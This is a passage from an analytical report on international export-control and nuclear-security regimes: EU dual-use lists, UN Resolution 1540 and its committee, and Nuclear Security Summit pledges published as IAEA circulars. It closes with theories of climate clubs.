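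European governments at first acted alone to control quantum computers and chipmaking tools. The Netherlands and Spain published national lists in 2023, and the Commission included them in its first compilation of such lists, according to VATupdate's *Trade controls the European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists* (2023). France issued an order on quantum computers and electronics equipment in February 2024. Finland, Germany, Italy and Sweden also adopted lists, which differed in wording and coverage.

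The regulation reduces the effect of these differences. Once the Commission has published a member's national list, other members can require licences for the same items (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). But they don't have to, so a buyer whom the Dutch refused could try a supplier in a member state that doesn't require a licence for the item.

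In September 2024, the United States introduced worldwide controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, but waived the licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls on the same items. The waiver gave other governments a direct commercial reason to match the American list, an incentive the clubs had never offered.

The EU then found a way to put such items into Annex I. Under the regulation, changes to the annex must reflect commitments that the member states have accepted under the clubs or treaties. In a white paper of January 2024, the Commission proposed that members accept commitments on items the clubs had failed to adopt, so that it could list them. On 23 May 2025 the members told the Commission that they had all accepted such commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".

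The 2025 update put these items under new codes in the 500s. The items include quantum computers, certain lithography machines for making chips, and metal 3D printers. A second batch, which took effect in November 2026, covers data-centre chips with as little as about a quarter of the computing power the 2025 entry required, if their computing power per unit of area is high enough.

The legal reasoning is a little strained, because a commitment that Russia vetoed is hard to describe as a Wassenaar decision, and the EU does not quite claim that it is one. The practical case is stronger. Without a common list, European exporters would face several different national ones. It would also be odd to let Russia decide which European technology needs a licence while the EU is trying to keep that technology out of Russian weapons. The EU's ban on dual-use sales to Russia is tied to Annex I, so each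 new entry also extends the ban.

### Whether copying still spreads one standard

Singapore Customs' description of the EU list was accurate for the 2024 edition that Singapore copied, but it no longer quite is, because newer editions also contain controls that only European governments agreed on as a group. Norway uses the EU annex as its own list and, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026), will probably adopt the latest changes. If Panama's resolution still works as the Liège researchers described, Panama now controls quantum computers under a rule that no club adopted.

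This weakens one argument for copying the list. A government could previously tell critics that rivals had agreed to its contents, since Russia and the United States had both accepted most of the items. It can't say this about the 500 series. The list's purpose has also widened. The law firm CMS's *EU's common dual-use export control list set for update* (2025) presents the update as part of an effort to turn export controls into a tool of economic security. China's complaint that a few rich countries restrict technology for their own advantage is more persuasive against a list of data-centre chips than against a list of nerve-agent ingredients.

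Countries that copy control lists still end up with nearly the same standard for nuclear, chemical and biological goods, although many use an old edition. The new EU-only entries deal mainly with chips, quantum technology and advanced manufacturing, and none appears to concern biology. Several overlapping lists now cover those newer fields, so a country that copies has to choose whose list to follow. The EU-only entries have 500-series codes, which make them easy to leave out. Malaysia and Singapore, which trade heavily with China, can omit them the next time they issue an order, but Bosnia and Panama would first have to change the rules that tie their lists to the EU's.

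## The Security Council makes export controls a duty of every state, 2004–2026

Governments outside the clubs can choose whose list to copy, but since 28 April 2004 they have been legally required to have export controls. On that day, the fifteen members of the Security Council voted unanimously for Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind all UN members when it finds a threat to international peace.

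The Council had used this power in a similar way once before. Shortly after the attacks of September 2001, Resolution 1373 ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime. It also noted the link between terrorism and the illegal movement of nuclear, chemical and biological materials. A briefing by the London institute Chatham House treats that link as part of the background to Resolution 1540. On 23 September 2003 President Bush asked the General Assembly for a new resolution. He wanted all states to criminalise the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, adopt strict export controls "consistent with international standards", and secure sensitive materials on their territory.

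### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran the laboratory where Pakistan enriched uranium for its nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s he also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of private businessmen. For the Libyan order, a Malaysian factory machined centrifuge parts, and a trading firm in Dubai arranged the shipping. Suppliers in Switzerland, Türkiye and South Africa worked on other equipment. In October 2003 American and British officials had a German-owned ship diverted to Italy, where inspectors found crates of the Malaysian parts bound for Libya.

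The NPT binds governments, and Malaysia's government had not sold Libya anything. The factory had not needed a Malaysian export licence either. But the network also bought from companies in Switzerland and other supplier-club members, which did have export controls. Scott Jones wrote in a 2006 article for the Arms Control Association that much of this kind of trade exploited loopholes in the major suppliers' laws. Giving every state similar laws would therefore have made Khan's business harder but might not have stopped it.

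The public scandal made Bush's proposal harder to oppose but cannot have prompted it, because he made the proposal before the ship was stopped. American intelligence had, however, been following Khan for years. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, twelve weeks before the vote, while Pakistan held one of the Council's ten elected seats.

### What the resolution requires

The UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) runs to twelve operative paragraphs, three of which matter most for export controls.

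| Paragraph | What states must or should do | Key verb |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, moving or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from financing or assisting such acts | "Decides" (binding) |
| 3 | Secure "related materials", police borders, and control exports, transit and re-export, with penalties for violations | "Decides" (binding) |
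| 6 | Develop national control lists "when necessary" | "Calls upon" (not binding) |

A non-state actor is a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The resolution focuses on such actors partly because the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mainly bind governments. This focus was also politically convenient, because states with and without nuclear weapons could agree to keep them from smugglers and terrorists without settling who else should have them. The definition suited Pakistan in particular, because Khan had worked for the state but said he had made his sales without its authority, which would make him a non-state actor.

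Paragraph 3 is broader than this history suggests. It requires controls "to prevent the proliferation" of these weapons and does not mention non-state actors. John Wolf, then the American official responsible for non-proliferation, argued that the resolution also covered deals between states. The wording supports his reading, under which a government must control sales of centrifuge parts to another government's weapons programme as well as to a terrorist group.

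The paragraph also covers parts of a deal that the clubs' guidelines had largely omitted, such as brokering, transit, financing and transport. The case of Asher Karni, an Israeli businessman in Cape Town, shows why these steps need controls. US authorities arrested him in January 2004 for re-exporting American-made triggered spark gaps from South Africa to Pakistan. Hospitals use these electrical switches in machines that break up kidney stones, but the switches can also set off a nuclear weapon. A sale to a South African hospital would have looked harmless to a licensing officer in Washington, but the dangerous step was the re-export.

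### The footnote on "related materials"

Paragraph 3 applies to "related materials", which the resolution defines in a footnote. An item counts if it could help someone develop, make or use the weapons or their means of delivery, and is on a national control list or "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements". The resolution never names the supplier clubs, but diplomats commonly call them "arrangements", and in the preamble the Council also welcomes the work of "multilateral arrangements which contribute to non-proliferation".

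This wording let the Council draw on the clubs' lists without formally endorsing groups that most states did not belong to. It also avoided the term "dual-use goods". Jones thought that openly trying to restrict trade in such goods would have made the resolution harder to adopt, although weapons programmes buy exactly these goods.

Suppose a company in Kenya, which belongs to none of the clubs, wants to export the 50-litre fermenter described earlier. The Australia Group controls fermenters of that size, so the vessel is probably "related material", and Kenya must have "appropriate effective" controls over its export. The Council did not say whether Kenya must adopt the club's 20-litre threshold, require a licence for every sale, or keep up with changes the club makes after 2004. A Kenyan official could reasonably conclude either that copying the club's list is the safest way to comply or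 that a general law against helping weapons programmes is enough for a country that makes few fermenters.

In the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's commentary *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the Japanese international lawyer Masahiko Asada criticises the definition in the resolution's footnote. He finds that only one of the treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention, contains a suitable list. National lists exist only in states that already have export controls, so they give no guidance to the states that most need it. This leaves the clubs' lists, which are public but were written by and for their members.

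The Council has made those lists binding on all states in one case. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, it had the lists reissued as UN documents and forbade all states to supply North Korea with the items on them. Asada suggests that the Council make the lists part of the general duty by referring to the same documents in a new resolution. The Kenyan official would then know what to control. But rules written by a few dozen exporting states would become law for every state, and China, which has led the complaint about such rules since 2021, could veto the resolution.

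### How the sponsors won a unanimous vote

The United States negotiated with the other four permanent members for about six months before the elected members received a draft in March 2004. China objected to an explicit reference to interdiction (stopping and searching ships on suspicion), and the United States dropped it. Paragraph 10 of the resolution asks states only to take "cooperative action" against trafficking, consistent with international law. *Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the lawyer Merav Datan (2005), describes how a plan aimed mainly at stopping proliferators became a narrower code of conduct that all five permanent members could accept.

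Many other governments were uneasy about the draft resolution, and dozens of them spoke at an open debate on 22 April. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recalls that the Council did not adopt the text easily. The governments objected most to the Council's role. States normally take on general duties by negotiating and ratifying treaties, which any state can decline to join, but here fifteen governments proposed to tell all the others what laws to pass, with no end date.

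India, which had no seat on the Council, complained that it was taking on "new and wider powers of legislation". According to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, India asked "who will monitor the monitors?" It also said it would not accept outside standards on matters that belonged to its parliament. Pakistan argued that a body in which five nuclear-armed states hold vetoes should not oversee non-proliferation. After Khan's confession, it also had reason to fear that others would use the resolution against its own nuclear programme. Many non-aligned states wanted a negotiated treaty and disliked a text that addressed proliferation but demanded nothing new of states that already had nuclear weapons.

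The sponsors answered that a treaty would take years, and that the states with the weakest controls could refuse to join it. They also made some concessions. The final preamble encourages states to carry out their disarmament treaties fully and affirms that non-proliferation should not hamper peaceful trade. Paragraph 5 provides that the resolution does not change any state's rights under the NPT or the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Paragraph 2 requires states to pass laws "in accordance with their national procedures". Britain assured the Council that the text did not authorise the use of force, and any sanctions for non-compliance would need a further decision. Pakistan then voted in favour but repeated that the Council could not legislate for the world.

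India's objection was serious, because the Council's authority to deal with threats to peace does not obviously extend to writing permanent rules for every country's customs service. But the two most prominent critics complied quickly. Pakistan passed an export control act in September 2004 and offered other countries help with theirs. India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in June 2005. In February 2026, India and the UN's disarmament office trained more than twenty officials from nine countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam, in how to implement the resolution.

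To reach agreement, the Council accepted a duty that is hard to enforce. It left "appropriate" and "effective" undefined, and it gave nobody else the authority to rule that a particular state's controls fall short. Asada argues that because the Council also set no deadline, a state is technically never in breach, however long it waits. That may go too far, since the duty is binding even without a deadline.

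### The committee and its matrices

Paragraph 4 set up a committee of all fifteen Council members, at first for two years, and called on states to report to it within six months. The Council has kept renewing the committee's mandate, and in November 2022 extended it to 30 November 2032.

When a state reports, a group of experts that assists the committee enters the state's laws and regulations into a matrix, a table with a row for each duty and separate columns for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. One cell might record whether the state has a law on re-exporting biological materials, and another whether that law carries penalties. The committee sends the matrix to the state for comment and can publish it. It presents the matrices as an aid to implementation and does not use them to judge compliance.

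The experts may not approach a government on their own initiative. They also cannot tell a state directly how best to carry out the resolution or where its greatest risks lie, according to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. A small port state with three trained officials therefore gets no official advice on whether to start with transit controls, laboratory security or a control list, and tends to start with whatever its ministries care about or a donor will pay for. The centre sees some value in the reporting itself, because customs, health, trade and foreign ministry officials have to talk to one another to fill in the forms.

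The committee also tries to match states that want help with states that offer it. Jones called the resolution an "unfunded mandate", since it invites richer states to assist but does not oblige them to. By 2006, 46 states had offered help and 32 had asked for it, but many of the requests were vague. Iran, for example, welcomed expertise and money and said specific requests might follow. Malaysia, whose factory had supplied Khan, reported needing no assistance, six years before it passed an export control law. A UN account of a Council meeting in August 2025 mentions 33 requests from 24 states. Much of the help comes from the American and European programmes, which can pay for their own projects without going through the committee.

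Costa Rica is still writing a voluntary national action plan for the resolution, 22 years after the Council imposed the duty. The UN and the Organization of American States are helping. The country held a first workshop in August 2025 and a second in April 2026, paid for by Germany and attended by more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), the newsletter of the UN disarmament office's support unit. Getting so many ministries to work on export controls is an achievement in a country with little weapons-related industry. By August 2025, 48 states had submitted such plans.

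Disputes among the Council's members have slowed the 1540 Committee too. In August 2025 its chair told the Council that members were still trying to agree on a programme of work for a period ending in January 2026. In March 2026 the United States, as president of the Council, had to present the committee's annual briefing because members had not appointed chairs for the year. The group of experts also had unfilled posts.

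In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider writing a voluntary technical guide for states. By March 2026 the committee had published the first such guide, on export controls. The Kenyan official can work from it, but because it is voluntary, it does not settle what "appropriate effective" requires.

### What states have reported

Nearly every state has now reported to the 1540 Committee at least once. About a third had not done so when the committee's first mandate ended in April 2006. Ten years later 176 had reported, and in November 2025 the committee's chair put the number at 185 of 193. UNODA counted 157 states with an official point of contact by March 2026, up from 123 in 2020. A survey that year reached 105 of the contacts but got only 34 replies, many from officials who found reporting difficult or were unsure of their role.

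A first report can be five lines long, as Yemen's was, so the matrices are more informative. The 1540 Committee (2025) has carried out comprehensive reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022. For the 2022 review, a background paper compared the measures recorded in the matrices with all those that states could have taken. The small secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention quoted the results in its statement to the review, BWC ISU (2022):

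| Weapon type | Share of possible measures recorded, all states |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | 61% |
| Chemical | 58% |
| Biological | 50% |

These are averages over all the duties, from criminal prohibitions to physical security, so they don't show whether every state had half of the biological measures or half the states had all of them. States had made the most progress on prohibiting non-state actors from having the weapons, while many still had gaps in export controls and in securing materials. We would expect this, since creating a criminal offence takes much less effort than setting up a licensing office.

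Biology may come last because it has the weakest institutions. The IAEA inspects nuclear material, and the organisation that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention inspects chemical plants and presses its members to pass laws, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Pathogens are also harder to account for than uranium, because they occur in nature and laboratories can grow more of them.

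The figures measure what is written in law, so a state gets credit for a penalty in its statute even if no prosecutor has ever used it. After the 2022 review, the 1540 Committee called full implementation "a long-term task". The next review, due in 2027, will rely on the same kind of matrix, and the committee asked states to send updated information for it by the end of May 2026.

### Whether the resolution caused the laws

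Many states passed export control laws after 2004, but many had done so before, and those that followed usually had another reason to act.

| State | Law | Other influences |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | In force January 2003 | Passed before the resolution |
| Pakistan | September 2004 | The Khan scandal and American pressure |
| India | June 2005 | Talks with the United States on nuclear trade |
| United Arab Emirates | 2007 | American threat of stricter licensing for states that let goods be diverted |
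| Malaysia | 2010 | The prime minister's meeting with President Obama |
| Philippines | 2015 | American and European assistance |

The resolution may still have made a difference in these cases. American officials could ask Malaysia for a law more easily once the Security Council had required one, and Malaysian ministers could present it at home as a UN duty. The resolution probably worked this way in many places, by strengthening a demand that came from somewhere else. On its own, it resembles coercion without a penalty and so puts little pressure on states.

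Resolution 1540's influence is easier to trace in the law of states that already had controls. When the EU replaced its dual-use regulation in 2009, it added rules on brokering and on goods passing through its territory. It might have done so anyway after the Khan affair, but *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (Council of the European Union, 2009) cites the resolution as requiring such controls. Countries that later copied more than the EU's control list could adopt these rules too.

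In *Complying by Denying* (2011), the political scientists Douglas Stinnett, Bryan Early and two co-authors compared countries to ask why some develop non-proliferation export controls and others do not. They stressed state capacity, finding that governments with more money and better administration had gone further. This fits the weakness of the resolution, which orders states to control exports but does not supply the staff to do it, and it supports the case for aid. But capable states also tend to be rich, to export more advanced goods and to belong to the clubs, so it is hard to tell from a comparison of countries whether they went further because they were more able to control exports or because they had more reason to.

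South-East Asia has several important ports and electronics industries, and American, European and Japanese officials have encouraged export controls there for two decades. Yet UNODA reported in June 2026 that only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had enacted export control laws. The resolution's legal force cannot have been a strong motive for the other five, which still had no such law after 22 years. The association's leaders are preparing a declaration on export controls.

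Kenya is now trying to fill the gap with a proposed law, *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026* (2026). The bill would let inspectors enter premises and search vehicles or ships, and would let the state keep seized goods even without a prosecution. It also provides for exporters who report their own violations. An enforcement agency needs these powers, but Kenya will still have to hire and train inspectors to use them.

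Outside assessors rate enforcement most highly in states where the resolution had least to add. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023) lists sixteen countries, including Australia and the United States, as having effective controls in place, and all sixteen belong to all four supplier clubs. At a forum in Manila in March 2026, Japanese and Philippine officials agreed that lists and licensing procedures were no longer enough to judge the newer systems by, and that how early officials spot a risky sale and whether companies check their own customers mattered just as much. The committee collects no regular figures on these last two points, or on how many licences each state refuses.

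## Nuclear Security Summit pledges move to the International Atomic Energy Agency, 2010–2026

Resolution 1540 also obliges every state to guard its nuclear material, but its terms are as vague as those on exports. The IAEA has published detailed advice on guards, barriers and transport since the 1970s, but following it was voluntary. IAEA safeguards inspectors check whether a government has diverted its material, not whether thieves could steal it.

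In April 2009 President Obama set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, and a year later he brought leaders from 47 countries to Washington to work on it. Seoul hosted a second summit in 2012 and The Hague a third in 2014, with 53 countries at each. Kile, in *International cooperation to enhance nuclear security*, counts 52 countries at the last summit, held in Washington on 31 March and 1 April 2016.

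The organisers chose whom to invite and did not require NPT membership, so India, Israel and Pakistan attended all four summits. The organisers never invited Iran, North Korea or Syria. In December 2010 Belarus agreed to give up its stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it usable in a bomb, and in return the United States said it would welcome Belarus at the Seoul summit. Belarus suspended the arrangement in 2011 after new American sanctions over political repression, and the summit took place without Belarus.

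### Communiqués, national pledges and gift baskets

Every participant had to accept the communiqué issued at the end of each summit, so the text was cautious. The leaders in Seoul did set a goal of bringing an important treaty amendment into force by 2014, but it didn't take effect until 2016.

National pledges could be more precise because a government needed nobody else's agreement to make one. In 2010 Ukraine promised to get rid of its highly enriched uranium by the next summit, and the last shipment left a few days before the leaders met in Seoul. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, points out that countries also submitted progress reports at each summit. A leader who had made a pledge in 2010 therefore had a reason to fulfil it by 2012.

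A "gift basket" was a joint pledge by summit participants that wanted to go further than the communiqué. The Nuclear Security Summit's *2014 Gift Baskets* include pledges on smuggling, transport security and the forensic tracing of seized material. A reluctant state could stay out of a basket but could not block it, whereas a single member of a supplier club can veto a new control for everyone.

### How one gift basket became INFCIRC/869

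At The Hague, 35 of the 53 countries signed a gift basket called "Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation". Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign, so it covered only half of the eight nuclear-armed states at the summit.

In October 2014 the Netherlands sent the statement to the IAEA on behalf of the signatories and asked the secretariat to bring it to the attention of all members. The IAEA published it as information circular INFCIRC/869, *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2014). The nuclear suppliers had published their guidelines through the same channel in 1978. Any IAEA member can now subscribe to the statement in two steps, according to *What are INFCIRCs?* by the World Institute for Nuclear Security, a training body in Vienna. The member's mission in Vienna tells the sponsoring country, then sends the IAEA a diplomatic note and asks the agency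 to circulate it.

Suppose a country with one research reactor subscribes. It makes four commitments, according to NTI's *Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence*, written by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington:

- It accepts the IAEA's basic principles, so it needs a law on nuclear security, a body responsible for enforcing it, and penalties for theft and sabotage.
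- It will "meet the intent" of the IAEA's detailed recommendations. It should work out, for example, how many attackers the reactor's guards might face, how well armed they might be and whether an employee might help them, and then choose guards and barriers to match.
- It will keep improving by assessing itself, periodically hosting a review by foreign experts, and acting on their advice.
- It will make sure that the managers and staff responsible for security are "demonstrably competent".

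The statement also contains 14 optional actions, such as improving cyber security or paying into the IAEA's security fund.

The Belfer Center notes that the promises on peer review and competence go beyond the IAEA's recommendations. They are also the easiest to check, since an outsider can see whether a review team has visited. The promise to "meet the intent" is much looser. Another summit document, the *Joint Statement on Certified Training*, says subscribers do so "at their own discretion".

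Publication by the IAEA does not make these commitments stricter. The agency circulates new subscriptions only "for the information of all Member States", according to its *Communication dated 7 February 2020 received from the Permanent Mission of Switzerland* (2020). It does not inspect the subscriber's reactor, and the pledge contains no explicit duty to report, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Consolidated Reporting*. NTI suggests that subscribers publish summaries of their laws, training rules and review findings, but a state that publishes nothing does not break the pledge.

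A small group wrote the pledge in the circular, but any IAEA member can help draft the guidance behind it, which is an advantage over adherence to a supplier club. WNTI (2025), which represents companies that transport nuclear material, reported that 49 countries attended a meeting of the guidance committee at which revisions of four basic documents were under way. The pledge refers to particular editions, including the fifth revision of the recommendations on physical protection, so it is unclear whether subscribers will feel bound by the next ones.

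### Who joined later

Jordan became the 36th subscriber in November 2015. The White House's *Update on Joint Statement on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation* called Jordan the first country to subscribe outside the summit process, although it had attended the summits. Switzerland, another regular attendee, subscribed in February 2020.

Accounts of the 2016 summit usually include China and India among the new subscribers. Neither appears on the IAEA's page for the circular or in WINS's *Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation*, an undated list of 36 countries. The WINS list also omits Jordan, so it can't reliably show which countries haven't subscribed. The total is 37 without China and India and 39 with them, about a fifth of all states in either case. If they did join, they matter more than the other late subscribers because both have nuclear weapons and growing nuclear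 industries.

All 39 countries had attended at least one summit. Opening the pledge to every IAEA member seems to have brought in some summit participants that had not joined it at The Hague, but no countries that had not been invited to the summits.

Several later gift baskets also became circulars. In February 2018 Malaysia subscribed to eight of the circulars in one letter, according to the IAEA. Besides the subjects in the table, these eight covered certified training for security managers (INFCIRC/901), preparation for nuclear and radiological terrorism (904), detection systems (905), transport security (909) and highly radioactive sealed sources (910).

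| Joint pledge | Subject | States |
|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/869 | Following IAEA security guidance | 37, or 39 with China and India |
| INFCIRC/899 | Principles of the Nuclear Security Contact Group | Dozens |
| INFCIRC/908 | Employees who might steal or sabotage | 33 |
| INFCIRC/912 | Ending civilian use of highly enriched uranium | 21 |
| 2016 gift basket | Cyber security at nuclear plants | 29 |
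| 2016 gift basket | National training centres | 28 |

The figure for INFCIRC/908 comes from WINS's *Insider Threat Mitigation*. Its list of subscribers is roughly alphabetical until the last six names, which suggests that those states joined after the summit. They include Slovakia and Slovenia, which never attended a summit, so a circular can reach states outside the original group. But both belong to the European Union and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so they probably needed little persuading.

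China joined the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Cyber Security* (2016) and its *Joint Statement on Nuclear Training and Support Centres*, but it is not on the list for insider threats. States could choose the pledges they found convenient, which raised participation but makes the totals a poor measure of commitment.

### Objections from Russia and from uninvited states

In late 2014 Russia announced that it would not attend the final summit. It argued that a limited group of countries should not write instructions for organisations with a wider membership, and that the IAEA should lead on nuclear security. Russia probably had other reasons too, since it had annexed Crimea earlier that year and its relations with the United States had collapsed. Still, the leaders who met in 2016 did roughly what Russia had objected to by adopting action plans for the IAEA, the United Nations,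 the police organisation Interpol, and two looser partnerships, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism and the Global Partnership against weapons of mass destruction.

The leaders could not give these bodies orders, so in the plans they promised to support certain activities as members. The Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Promoting Full and Universal Implementation of UNSCR 1540*, a gift basket, enlisted regional organisations to help. This answers the legal complaint fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to a government that had no part in writing the plans and then faced a bloc of fifty countries at the IAEA with a common programme.

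Iran held its own nuclear conference in Tehran a few days after the first summit, and its general position has not softened since. In September 2026 it told the IAEA's board that responsibility for nuclear security "rests exclusively with each State" and that the agency should help on request (Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026). Other governments insist on a milder version of this position. The IAEA's 2025 resolution on nuclear security describes joining the relevant agreements as a "voluntary and sovereign decision", according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace.

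Russia's absence damaged at least one of the action plans, the one for the Global Initiative. Russia and the United States had founded the initiative, which grew to 89 countries that trained officials and ran exercises. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the two governments agreed to pause its meetings, and it has been suspended since. The United States set up a replacement forum, and 63 countries attended its first meeting in Bucharest in November 2024. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace doubts whether the forum will last, because it began in the final weeks of the Biden administration.

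### After the leaders stopped meeting

On the last day of the 2016 summit, the participants who wanted to continue founded the Nuclear Security Contact Group through the White House's *Joint Statement on Sustaining Action To Strengthen Global Nuclear Security* (2016). Officials would meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference to follow up on the pledges. The IAEA published the group's principles as INFCIRC/899, so states that had missed the summits could join. For recent years, the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace found no public information on new members or specific activities. The group may still be meeting privately, but a private meeting of diplomats puts much less pressure on a government than a summit where its president has to report.

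The IAEA's own ministerial conferences, which are open to all members, were the other intended successor. The February 2020 conference adopted a ministerial declaration that encouraged states to reduce civilian stocks of highly enriched uranium "on a voluntary basis". The May 2024 conference produced only a statement by its two presidents, which is weaker because it does not commit the ministers who attended. The weaker outcome was a predictable result of moving to a larger body where Russia and Iran have seats.

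Funding has also been erratic. The IAEA pays for much of its security work from a voluntary fund, and the amount allotted from it fell from €48 million in 2023 to €28 million in 2024. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace finds the drop worrying, though by its own figures the allotments were even lower in 2021 (€23 million) and 2022 (€20 million). The more important figure may be the €37 million or so that the IAEA still lacked for work its members had called a priority.

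### Whether governments kept their promises

The best evidence that countries kept their pledges concerns uranium, because the amounts removed can be weighed. By the end of 2024, 109 research reactors and isotope plants had switched from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium or closed, and 48 countries and Taiwan had given up 6,934 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Not all of this resulted from the summits, since the conversion work began in the 1970s, but some of it followed directly from pledges. At the 2016 summit, Japan promised to send away the highly enriched uranium from a research facility at Kyoto University. The material has gone to the United States, and in 2025 the university finished converting the facility to low-enriched uranium.

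Governments have been worse at reporting. INFCIRC/912 includes a standard form on which subscribers can declare their civilian stocks of highly enriched uranium. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace looked at six subscribers that hold such uranium and found that only Australia and Norway had ever submitted the form. Nobody has done so since 2020. France, Germany and Britain publish their stocks in a different IAEA document instead. At the NPT's 2022 review conference, South Korea, the Netherlands and Norway still urged other countries to join the pledge, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

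The INFCIRC/869 pledge has probably made some governments more open about their peer reviews, but it is probably not the main reason states ask for one. Seven countries have published parts of their review reports, and all seven subscribe to the pledge: Australia, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. But the two countries that hosted review teams in 2025, Bangladesh and Kenya, are not on the public lists of subscribers, and neither is Pakistan, which planned to host a team in 2026. These three may simply have wanted the expert advice, which the IAEA offers to any member.

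Governments have also gradually published less about how they apply the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection since the summits ended, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace. The working group on insider threats updated its circular in August 2024 but issued no edition of its annual newsletter in 2025. Because nobody verifies the pledges, outsiders rely heavily on what subscribers choose to reveal, and they can now less easily tell whether security at nuclear sites has worsened.

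### The amended convention

The summits also promoted the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty in force since 1987 that mainly protects material during international transport. It also requires parties to criminalize certain acts, such as receiving or using nuclear material without lawful authority in a way likely to cause serious harm (text reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). A 2005 amendment extended the duty of protection to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage, and added sabotage to the crimes. The amendment binds its parties to principles that are voluntary under INFCIRC/869.

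The amendment took effect on 8 May 2016, five weeks after the last summit, once the required two-thirds of the convention's parties had ratified it. In December 2025 the amended convention had 137 parties, over three times as many as INFCIRC/869 has subscribers. They include Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan. One reason so many states joined is surely that all parties to the original treaty could take part in negotiating the amendment, so joining did not mean endorsing another group's text.

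The summits probably sped up ratification of the amendment. By the end of 2015, 93 parties had ratified it, well under half of them before the first summit. Another 15 ratified in 2016. The yearly number then fell to seven in 2017 and never exceeded five after that, and in 2025 only Mongolia ratified. Part of the decline was inevitable, because the states most willing to join had already done so. But 28 parties to the original convention still had not accepted the amendment, and their leaders no longer had to explain the delay to fifty others at a summit.

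The parties held their first conference to review the amended convention in March 2022, a year late because of the pandemic. Four states ratified the amendment that year, up from two the year before, and Hiroshima for Peace notes that Brazil ratified about ten days before the conference opened. A public deadline may still prompt a few states to ratify. Another review conference requires a request from a majority of the parties, and at least five years must pass between conferences, so the next can be held in 2027 at the earliest.

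Even this binding treaty has no inspectors. Parties must tell the IAEA about the laws they pass to carry it out, but they need not share anything that would endanger the security of their nuclear material. This exception is sensible because a published guard plan would help a thief, but a government with poor guards can also use it to justify disclosing nothing about them.

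## Theories of growth from small clubs, tested against the export-control record

The best-developed theories of how rules spread from a small group come from scholars of climate change and trade. The climate scholars were mostly reacting to the failure of global agreements. Nearly every state joined the United Nations climate convention of 1992, but the talks under it moved slowly. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. The economist William Nordhaus wrote in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that few people noticed or mourned when the protocol's first limits ran out at the end of 2012. Governments had failed to agree on a successor at Copenhagen in 2009, and the next round of talks did not aim for a treaty before 2020. *Building Blocks for Global Climate Protection* gives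 that delay as a reason to try smaller forms of cooperation in the meantime.

*What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation* (Victor 2016) explains why the UN climate talks stalled. If every government must agree, the least ambitious ones set the terms. If only the more ambitious governments bind themselves, as at Kyoto, they leave out the countries where emissions are growing fastest. Falkner (2015) recorded that more and more analysts wanted small groups to replace the UN talks or work alongside them.

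### Ways to start small

Stewart, Oppenheimer and Rudyk (2017), in *Building blocks*, describe three strategies, all of which rely on motives other than protecting the climate:

- A club gives its members something that outsiders don't get. Canadian oil companies, for example, formed an alliance whose members share environmental technology without charging one another royalties.
- Linkage gives a new task to an existing organisation. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, agreed to limit hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not deplete ozone. The protocol already had a fund, technical assistance and the threat of trade sanctions.
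- A dominant actor sets a standard that others find hard to ignore. The European Union extended its carbon market to foreign airlines, which pushed the UN's aviation body into adopting a scheme of its own.

Stewart and colleagues call a group a "pseudo-club" if its benefits, such as a better reputation or an early say in a standard, are hard to keep from outsiders. Coalitions are looser still and only share information. Green (2015), in *The strength of weakness pseudo clubs in the climate regime*, studied groups that set standards for measuring carbon emissions. According to Stewart and colleagues, she found that such groups can spread a technical standard widely because joining is easy, but that they don't limit emissions unless governments regulate.

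Victor puts more weight on bargaining. In *The Case for Climate Clubs*, he proposes that enthusiastic countries use small groups to strike deals with reluctant ones, and that the groups then expand. A reluctant government might offer a plan to close coal plants, for instance, in return for money or technology. He also prefers non-binding pledges, because governments promise more when they don't fear breaking the law. He concluded from research on North Sea pollution that governments act on such pledges if ministers meet regularly and review one another's progress.

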